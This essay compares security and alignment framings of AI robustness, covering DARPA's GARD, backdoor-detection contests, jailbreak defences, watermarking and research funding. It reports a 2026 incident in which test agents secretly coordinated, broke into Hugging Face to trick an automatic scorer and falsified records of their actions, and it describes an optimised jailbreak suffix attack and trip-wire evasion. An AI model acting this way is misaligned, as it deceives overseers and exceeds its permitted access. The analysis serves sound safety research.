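An evasion attack is a similar search, in which the attacker looks for inputs that a model gets badly wrong. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a system has "an adversarial relationship with its reward function", although there is no attacker. One difference is that training has no equivalent of ε, the limit on how far an attacker may change the input, so a system in training can try anything it is capable of, however far from what its developers intended.

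Developers often use a neural network to compute the reward. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that such networks must be adversarially robust, which is the most direct use alignment research has for GARD's subject. However, Amodei and colleagues expected resistance to adversarial examples to deal with only "a subset" of reward hacking. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward depends on how clean a neural network rates the office from camera images. The robot might arrange the dirt in a pattern that the network misclassifies as clean floor. That is an adversarial example, and a more robust network would help. The robot might instead throw a sheet over the mess. The network's output would then be correct, since no mess is visible, and making it more robust would not help because the developers rewarded the absence of visible mess rather than actual cleaning.

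### Four points of difference

| | Security framing | Alignment framing |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the failure | an outsider who tampers with inputs or training data | developers who chose a poor objective or training method, or the model in pursuing its own goal |
| What counts as failure | a wrong answer where the right one is known | behaviour the developers did not intend, even if it scores well |
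| What a fix looks like | a defence that restores the right answer under attack | better oversight and training, with containment in case they fail |
| How researchers measure success | accuracy recovered against a stated attacker | no agreed score; rates of known bad behaviour, stress tests and investigations |

GARD's main score, DFOM, is the share of an attack's damage that a defence undoes, so it is undefined when there is no attack. Full recovery means restoring the undefended model's normal accuracy, so a defence that returned a badly designed model to its usual level of error would score a perfect 1.

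The score also requires testers who know the right answers, as GARD's did. A long piece of work by an AI system may have no answer key, and the people judging it may not be able to tell good work from bad. Shah and colleagues therefore start with oversight. They want to use AI to help people judge a model's work, train the model on those judgements, and choose the training cases so that the model also behaves well outside them. They call this last step "robust training", using "robust" in a sense that doesn't require an attacker.

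For their second line of defence, Shah and colleagues assume that the first has failed. Developers treat the model as an untrusted insider, restrict what it can access and monitor what it does. Shah and colleagues took much of this approach from general computer security, which DARPA had excluded from GARD.

In both security and alignment, a fix can improve test results without much improving what the test was meant to measure. Adversarial training prepares a model mainly for the attacks its developer used in training. Shah and colleagues warn that training a model against a monitor may teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of avoiding it.

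### The case for security: claims that can fail a test

A good argument for the security framing is that its claims are specific enough to be proved wrong. When developers state a threat model, other researchers know what would refute their claim, and Tramèr and colleagues refuted thirteen such claims. The claim that a model does what its developers intend is much harder to refute, because developers rarely write down their intentions for every situation.

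Shah and colleagues apply this discipline to misuse. They recommend giving a red team full knowledge of the safeguards, or weakening the safeguards it faces, because a real attacker may put in more effort. They also recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, much as GARD separated testers from performers. Yet they concede that these tests measure how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model, and that relating this to the overall risk needs more research. GARD's scores had the same limitation, since a high DFOM against patches doesn't measure how often an enemy will use them.

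The other part of the argument, that attackers are real, is weaker than it sounds. Criminals do evade phishing detectors, but DARPA set up SABER partly because nobody had demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings.

Alignment researchers now have real cases too. In 2016 their examples were a fictional robot and some video game programs that exploited bugs. By the summer of 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Security researchers can still define their problem more precisely, but they no longer clearly have more evidence from real events.

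### The case for alignment: a robust model with the wrong goal

The alignment argument rests mainly on logic. A model can resist every hostile input and still pursue the wrong goal. For example, if the cleaning robot's reward rises with the amount of bleach it uses, it may pour bleach down the drain even if nothing can fool its camera, and seeing accurately would help it do so.

This argument is strongest for systems that plan and act. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that most technologies are tools without goals, but expected machine learning systems to become more like agents. An object detector doesn't plan. Its developers can still give it a poor objective, but they can usually find the resulting errors with ordinary tests.

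A well-aligned model can still do harm on somebody else's behalf. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think alignment methods could avoid this in principle, and they list robustness among the techniques that seem essential for reducing the risk. Alignment and robustness therefore don't guarantee each other.

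The two aims could even conflict. Amodei and colleagues suggested setting "trip wires", weaknesses that developers deliberately leave in a system to see whether it exploits them. They worried that a capable system might recognise a trip wire, avoid it and do less obvious harm elsewhere. A model that is better at recognising false inputs might also be better at recognising its developers' tests. This conjecture concerns capable agents and is no reason to leave an object detector open to attack.

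### Defences that serve both

Defenders of the security approach can reply that some of its methods are useful even when there is no attacker. The best example in the agencies' own research is TrojAI, whose searches for triggers also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that nobody had planted.

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a contest between researchers who hide backdoors and researchers who look for them, as practice for finding any hidden behaviour in a model, including behaviour that arose by accident. They also suggested planting such behaviour deliberately to check whether detectors could find it. IARPA's contest was already testing detectors this way on a large scale, though its testers did not adapt their backdoors to beat particular detectors.

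It is difficult to extend detection from planted behaviour to behaviour that arises by accident. TrojAI's testers could score every detector because they had planted the backdoors themselves and so knew the right answers. Nobody knows the right answers for a goal that a model picked up in training. Such a goal may also affect behaviour only occasionally and in many different ways, and some of TrojAI's detectors failed even on planted backdoors that worked unreliably. TrojAI's testers never saw a treacherous turn that they had not trained into a model.

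Backdoor contests are therefore more useful for ruling out detection methods than for approving them. If a detector can't find planted behaviour, there is little reason to trust it to find unintended behaviour. Finding planted behaviour is much weaker evidence that the detector would also find a model's unintended goals.

### A vehicle with a patch on its roof

Suppose an army's software searches overhead images for vehicles and misses a truck because the enemy has put an adversarial patch on its roof. The security framing fits this case well. Everyone agrees that the software should detect the truck. The enemy wants the truck to go unnoticed, may know what kind of detector the army uses, and can print a pattern but can't edit the image.

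GARD's methods would have helped a lot here. Armory's overhead tests simulate almost exactly this attack, and Segment and Complete defends against it. The army would still have to repeat the work with its own data and red team.

Alignment research has less to offer. The truck doesn't fit neatly into Shah and colleagues' scheme. It isn't misuse, because the adversary isn't the user, and it isn't misalignment, because the detector doesn't know that it is wrong. The nearest category is mistakes, which Shah and colleagues leave to standard safety engineering on the grounds that mistakes involve no adversary. They say their categories are not exhaustive, and GARD's central problem seems to be among those left out.

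The 2016 agenda offers some help, since a detector that could identify when it was performing badly could refer the picture to an analyst. This would work better when fog obscures the picture than when an enemy attacks the detector, because the enemy can design the patch to keep the detector's confidence score high.

The detector could also miss the truck without a patch, if its developers were tired of complaints about false alarms and penalised them too heavily in training. The result for the army would be the same, but no GARD defence would help, because there would be nothing to remove from the image, and the developers would need to change the training objective instead.

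### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, working as agents, could exploit software vulnerabilities. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test, and the agents were meant to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

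No outsider induced the attack, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The cause lay partly in the test and partly in earlier training. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and training had sometimes rewarded similar shortcuts. METR found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

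Before these details came out, *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described the case as an AI pursuing success in ways its creators didn't intend. The essay left open whether the model knew it was doing wrong. According to METR, the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. By Shah and colleagues' definition, this is misalignment rather than a mistake.

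The agents were deceptive in the alignment sense, because they tried to make cheating look legitimate to the scorer and some falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reported in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This is of limited comfort, because people depend on software to check work on this scale. METR's team had to rely on AI agents for much of its own reading, though it described them as often unreliable.

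A scorer that was harder to fool would probably not have prevented the break-in. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. They kept working on Hugging Face partly because of this belief.

GARD's methods would have done almost nothing about the original cause, because nobody had altered an input to make the agents misread their situation, and they mostly read it correctly. A backdoor scanner would probably have missed the problem too, because scanners search for a small pattern, a fixed phrase or a fixed response. The behaviour resembled a natural Trojan in that it had something like a trigger, but the trigger was a whole situation in which the agent had a task it couldn't solve and plenty of time to keep trying.

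They could have helped more with stopping the behaviour from spreading. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and ran the code. In this case, an input from an untrustworthy source did change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes a plan to make agents "adversarially robust over non-verified channels", wording close to GARD's.

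A test in GARD's style would give agents the same task with and without such messages and count how many stayed within their instructions. Testers would repeat it with a defence in place, then rewrite the messages to beat that defence. GARD's defences would not carry over, since its teams built them mainly for images, sound and video. Even a successful defence would not have stopped the agent that started the message board, because no other agent had persuaded it to. Some agents read the messages and refused to take part, so the messages did not affect all agents equally.

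Ordinary computer security would have done more to limit the damage, and OpenAI's report has separate chapters on the lessons for security and for alignment. The company is isolating its test systems more strictly and training models to say when a task is broken and to stop safely. When it later tested its models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

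How much of this counts as alignment is debatable. In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critic on the forum LessWrong worried that OpenAI was confusing treating symptoms with reducing misalignment. The hundredfold improvement came from changing the conditions around the model, so the same tendency may return under other conditions. OpenAI also designed that test after the incident, around behaviour it already knew about, much as the developers of a patch defence train it on patches they already have. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them. METR's own inquiry into Hugging Face covered the agents' reasoning, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

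## How the two accounts competed for researchers, money and policy

The security and alignment accounts of robustness competed only if one drew researchers, money or official attention away from the other. If that happened, there should be evidence of it, such as a laboratory that dropped one subject for the other, or a government that closed an alignment programme to pay for a security one. Shared staff and funding would suggest that the two did not compete. Evidence of sharing is easier to find, because papers name their funders, but there is no record of the papers that different funding would have made possible.

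### Robustness grants from a funder worried about AI risk

In about 2021, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a focus on potential risks from advanced AI, recommended at least seven three-year grants for research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". GARD was then in its early phases. The universities in the table received about $3.7 million between them.

| Researcher | University | Grant | University's link to GARD | Record |
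|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | $1,430,000 | performer | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | – | Good Ventures |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | performer | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | California, Berkeley | $330,000 | – | Open Philanthropy |
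| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | GARD-funded paper | Good Ventures |
| Cihang Xie | California, Santa Cruz | $265,000 | – | Open Philanthropy |

Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine learning spoofing* lists some of GARD's organisations, including MIT and Carnegie Mellon. The University of Southern California produced PatchZero, the patch defence, with GARD money. These three universities received more than half of the $3.7 million. Because the list is partial, a dash in the table doesn't prove that a university was outside the programme.

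A shared university is weak evidence, though, because a large one has many laboratories and the list doesn't show that Madry's or Kolter's own group had a GARD contract. The research itself overlapped more clearly. Madry, Schmidt, Tsipras and two others wrote a 2017 paper on adversarial training, which DARPA named as a baseline for GARD. Wagner had co-written a study of gradient masking. So a funder worried about advanced AI was paying for work that would have fitted easily into GARD.

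The purposes differed slightly. According to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, Jia's grant also covered "out-of-distribution generalization". This is performance on inputs unlike those in training, with or without an attacker, and it was what robustness mainly meant in the 2016 alignment agenda.

DARPA had far more money to attract researchers. The seven grants come to about $1.2 million a year, while DARPA requested $17.2 million for GARD in fiscal 2020. In total, the seven grants were worth only slightly more than the University of Maryland's GARD award. Open Philanthropy still came back to the field, which suggests it did not think military money had made its own unnecessary. Xie received another $114,000 in January 2023 for two graduate students, according to Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness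 Research (2023)*. Open Philanthropy also gave Carnegie Mellon $343,235 for Aditi Raghunathan's research on adversarial examples, having first supported her in August 2021.

Open Philanthropy later funded work on language models as well. Its *Purdue University Language Model Research* records $170,000 for work led by Xiangyu Zhang on protecting these models from adversarial attacks. Purdue had already developed several of the best backdoor scanners in IARPA's TrojAI contest.

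### GARD's contract number in papers on language models

Two papers from Tom Goldstein's group at Maryland give more direct evidence. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to mark text so that software can later tell that a language model wrote it. The follow-up was *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). Both papers acknowledge GARD, with the same contract number, and Open Philanthropy in the same paragraph. The other funders include the Navy's and Air Force's research offices, the National Science Foundation (NSF), Amazon and Capital One. (Open Philanthropy appears, oddly, under "commercial support".)

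A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each choice, the watermark uses the preceding text to select part of the vocabulary as a "green list", and makes the model somewhat more likely to pick from it. Readers shouldn't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. The test is

$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\,\gamma\,(1-\gamma)}}$$

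where T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary on each green list. With γ at 0.25, a person writing 200 tokens would use about 50 green ones by chance. If the text has 75, z is just over 4, which would be very unlikely without the watermark. In one test with a threshold of 4, the method detected 99.4% of about 500 watermarked passages.

Watermarking differs from GARD's stated subject, which was attacks that make a model give wrong answers. A watermarked model may be working as intended, and the concern is what people do with its text. The closest match in Maryland's original plans was a mention of "fake news detectors" in the announcement by its computing institute, UMIACS. GARD therefore seems to have kept supporting the researchers as they moved to a new subject.

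The security tradition shows more in the method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who stated a threat model and attacked their own watermark. When another language model replaced a tenth of the words, detection barely suffered. Replacing three tenths weakened the watermark more but made the text much less fluent. They also described how a user could scramble the green lists by telling the model to insert an emoji after every word and then deleting the emojis.

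Acknowledgements don't show how the money was divided between projects, and GARD may have paid for very little of the work on watermarks. But two members of Maryland's GARD team, Goldstein and Jonathan Katz, helped write the first paper, and both kinds of funder were willing to be named in it.

### Old defences against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. In a 2023 paper, the same Maryland group tested familiar kinds of defence against jailbreaks. The paper shows how well ideas from research on images carried over to language models. Its September 2023 version has no acknowledgements, so it isn't evidence of GARD funding.

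*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) used an attack that Kolter, one of Open Philanthropy's grantees, had developed with others. It adds a string of 20 tokens, usually gibberish, to a harmful request. An optimiser chooses the tokens, much as it would choose the pixels of an adversarial patch. The attack worked 79% of the time on the model Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco.

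The first defence was a filter that rejected text to which a language model assigned a very low probability. It caught almost every attack, but also rejected between 6% and 9% of ordinary requests. When the attacker tried to make the added text look more natural, the attack mostly stopped working. The second defence used another model to paraphrase each request, which tends to remove the gibberish. This lowered the success rate to 5% on Vicuna, the same as without an attack, and to 33% on Guanaco, compared with 31% without one. Paraphrasing also made the models' ordinary answers about 10% to 15% worse, and an attacker who knew the paraphrasing model could get round the defence.

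Adversarial training, the standard defence for images, failed when Jain and colleagues tried it on a language model. Creating one optimised attack could take hours, too long to repeat at every step of training, so they trained the model on harmful prompts written by people. The optimised attack still succeeded about 95% of the time.

Jain and colleagues concluded that language models needed different threat models. They argued that limiting the size of the change to a prompt makes little sense when nobody inspects the prompt, and proposed limiting how much computation the attacker can use instead. They also treated robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model as an aspiration, because the owners of commercial models keep their parameters secret. This departs from the advice of Carlini and colleagues to test against white-box attacks. Jain and colleagues wrote that parts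 of the field's traditional focus had "outlived their usefulness". But their favourable results for simple filters depended on the weak text optimisers of 2023, and they warned that this could change quickly.

The idea that the two accounts compete fits this case less well than it fits object detectors. The attacker is an outsider, as in the security account, but the attack defeats the developer's attempt to control the model's behaviour. Jain and colleagues called that attempt "alignment", although they meant only practical steps to moderate what a model says, which is much narrower than giving it the right goals.

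### Did military money choose the subjects?

Defence agencies also funded research that began closer to the alignment side. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), from laboratories at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of California, Berkeley, acknowledges funding from the Navy, Air Force and Army. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the same three services and DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme. That programme's official subject was everyday reasoning, so its name, as with GARD and watermarks, is a poor guide to what its researchers published.

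DARPA doesn't claim to be a neutral source of money. Matt Turek said in the CSIS interview that the agency was unlikely to act like the NSF and simply provide seed money. He said it starts from a gap in military capability or knowledge, and may fund work to "help balance research communities" because military, industrial and academic needs differ. GARD's rules steered its teams in some respects, for example by requiring them to work on still images and forbidding them to invent attacks.

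Researchers at Maryland were interested in the subject before they had the contract. According to the UMIACS announcement, the theoretical part of the project built on earlier research by Goldstein and John Dickerson. GARD probably let the group expand its existing work, and the later papers suggest that the group could still pursue other subjects.

None of this rules out displacement elsewhere. Acknowledgements show which researchers accepted military money, but not which refused it on principle or left the field for better-funded work. A stronger test would follow researchers from before 2019 and compare the later research topics of those who joined GARD with those of similar researchers who did not.

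### Britain's AI Security Institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change looks like a clear victory for the security account. Ministers said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons development, cyber attacks and crime, rather than on bias or freedom of speech.

So they set aside bias and speech rather than alignment. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as their developers intend. The government would probably not have done so if it had wanted to drop the subject. The new name may still have affected which researchers applied to work there, or how ministers judged its results, but it isn't evidence of a cut in alignment research.

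### DARPA takes the lead on interpretability and control

The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 put DARPA in charge of a research programme on adversarial robustness, interpretability and control. Adversarial robustness had been GARD's subject. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model, and control research tries to keep a model within limits even if it behaves badly. Both are prominent in alignment research.

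The plan justified this partly on military grounds. Breaking Defense quoted the plan's warning that developers often cannot explain a model's output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan also asked several departments to organise "AI hackathons", in which outsiders look for weaknesses.

Some people who worried about AI risk welcomed the arrangement. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, called the DARPA programme "great to see", but wanted it to add neglected subjects such as interactions between AI agents. The break-in at Hugging Face a year later suggests that this was good advice. ARI, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, also praised the plan's call for research on all three subjects, and neither organisation treated DARPA's leadership as a defeat for safety research.

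The result was AI Forge, which DARPA and the NSF announced on 1 June 2026 with a report on research challenges. They also issued a request for information, which asks outsiders for ideas but does not itself fund research. The agencies are working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to DARPA (2026), the report drew on a workshop held that January with eight leading AI companies and with chief AI officers from the Pentagon.

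The NSF's descriptions of the three subjects contain both accounts. The NSF says robust systems should keep working under attack from "a thinking adversary". It says control research should produce evidence that today's models stay within set limits, and lay the groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". The robustness aim resembles that of GARD's solicitation, while the control aim assumes that the AI system itself may become hard to control.

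Putting both in one programme doesn't settle how the agencies will divide the money. DARPA wrote in the report that a focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" towards capabilities that national security needs. Its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), argues that companies neglect many of these problems because they have no immediate commercial use. That is the clearest official statement that DARPA wants to influence what other people study, though it is only a statement of intent and doesn't cover what anyone would give up. If DARPA is right about the neglect, the programme may mostly draw people away from commercial work rather than from alignment.

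### What DARPA means by "alignment"

DARPA had already used the word for its own project. In 2022 it announced In the Moment, a programme on software for difficult decisions such as battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. Because experienced medics disagree about the right answer in such cases, scores like GARD's would be useless.

DARPA proposed to score the software against people instead. Researchers would identify and measure the attributes behind a trusted expert's choices, then build software with similar attributes and measure how closely it matched the expert, which DARPA called alignment. In the planned evaluation, medical professionals would review sets of decisions without knowing whether a person or a program had made them, and say which decision-maker they would trust.

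One medic might give priority to the most badly wounded and another to those most likely to survive. Software well aligned with the first could be badly aligned with the second. Alignment here means matching the judgement of a particular person or group, so somebody still has to choose whose judgement the army wants.

This addresses part of a problem that GARD did not address, but it is a narrower idea than alignment in Shah and colleagues' sense. A program could match a medic's choices in every test and still behave differently in a situation the tests didn't cover, and its score would not show whether it was imitating the medic only because it was being evaluated. That concern is remote for triage software that chooses among a few patients, but it would matter much more for an agent with broad access to other systems.

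### Officials' third concern, the model as a weapon

By 2026, senior officials were talking about a danger that neither account of robustness covered. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that AI companies had a responsibility to be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their models. Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that he was concerned about "cyber weapons" such as Anthropic's Mythos model. The attacker in Michael's case wants the model to work well, whereas GARD's typical attacker wanted it to fail.

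Robustness matters here too, since a company's safeguards are of little use if a jailbreak gets past them. Research like Jain and colleagues' is therefore more relevant to Michael's concern than most of GARD's work on patches. But his statement was about what companies owe the public and is not evidence that the Pentagon had moved money from one kind of research to another.

The intelligence agencies were also gaining influence over how the government tests models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that in August 2026 the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications and protects government networks, had a key role in a new voluntary testing programme. In October the White House launched a task force alongside six leading AI developers. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that, under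 the task force's plan, the Director of National Intelligence, whose office includes IARPA, may allow companies to set up a body to write their own safety and security standards.

This is better evidence of competition than the research grants are, but the competition is over who decides. An intelligence agency can test for both kinds of failure, and some politicians want it to. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration for stricter tests of security threats and of "sandbox evasion", in which a model bypasses the isolation of its test environment. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reported that they also wanted new safety standards. Secrecy would be the more likely problem, because agencies that keep results classified could leave outside alignment researchers with less to study, even if nobody cut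 their funding.

### The charge that "AI safety" weakened military standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have pushed aside safety engineering, the older discipline used for nuclear plants and military equipment. On this account, alignment researchers helped push it aside.

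Khlaaf and Myers West start with who sets the acceptable level of risk. In safety engineering, society decides how much harm to tolerate, through legislators and regulators as well as experts. Engineers then have to show that a particular system stays below that limit in a particular use. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. Nobody has agreed on comparable limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have set their own instead, and have used fear of an arms race with China to justify taking more risk.

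They also object to borrowed vocabulary, such as "safety case". The term traditionally means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specified use. AI companies apply it to broader claims, for example that a model will not try to undermine its developer's safety measures, without giving a numerical limit or defining "undermine". An official who knows the older meaning may think a system has passed a much stricter examination than it has.

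Their military example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to evaluate generative AI. They say it tested models' general capabilities instead of following established safety practice, and that it ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experiments. They place Britain's AI Security Institute in the same category, arguing that replacing "Safety" with "Security" in its name did not fix the underlying method.

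GARD's scores illustrate their point about thresholds. In safety engineering, the lowest of four standard levels allows a protective function to fail no more than 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest allows no more than 0.01%. A model might be 90% accurate normally and 10% accurate under attack. A defence that exactly met GARD's final target would recover 95% of that loss, raising accuracy under attack to 86%, so the model would still be wrong 14% of the time. The comparison is loose, because engineers can surround a model with other safeguards. But DARPA defined GARD's target as an improvement in accuracy and did not derive it from the harm a wrong answer could do in a given use.

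Parts of the critique have good answers. Traditional failure rates assume that failures occur with a stable probability. This isn't true under attack, as DARPA recognised when it excluded ordinary noise from GARD. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that security and safety affect each other, but a numerical limit for failures under attack would have to specify the attacker as well as the use.

Events have also weakened their complaint that alignment research rests on a "speculative ascription of autonomy" to models. They wrote this in April 2025, more than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. Researchers who ask whether a model will undermine its developer's safeguards no longer have only hypothetical cases to study. The demand for thresholds still stands, because the hundredfold improvement in OpenAI's later test doesn't establish that the remaining rate of break-ins is acceptable.

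It is also hard to tell how far the new vocabulary has changed military decisions. Khlaaf and Myers West show that companies define safety differently from safety engineers. To show that the Pentagon accepted a more dangerous system as a result, researchers would need to know the Pentagon's test methods and acceptance limits. Khlaaf and Myers West note that few details are public about how Task Force Lima's successor will test systems.

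AI Forge could support either answer to this question. Its control research is meant to produce verifiable evidence that a model stays within limits, which is closer to a traditional safety case than a general capability test is. But the programme is also based on the hypothesis, stated in DARPA's *AI Forge*, that such research can speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. Khlaaf and Myers West would want someone outside both groups to decide first how much risk from that adoption is acceptable.
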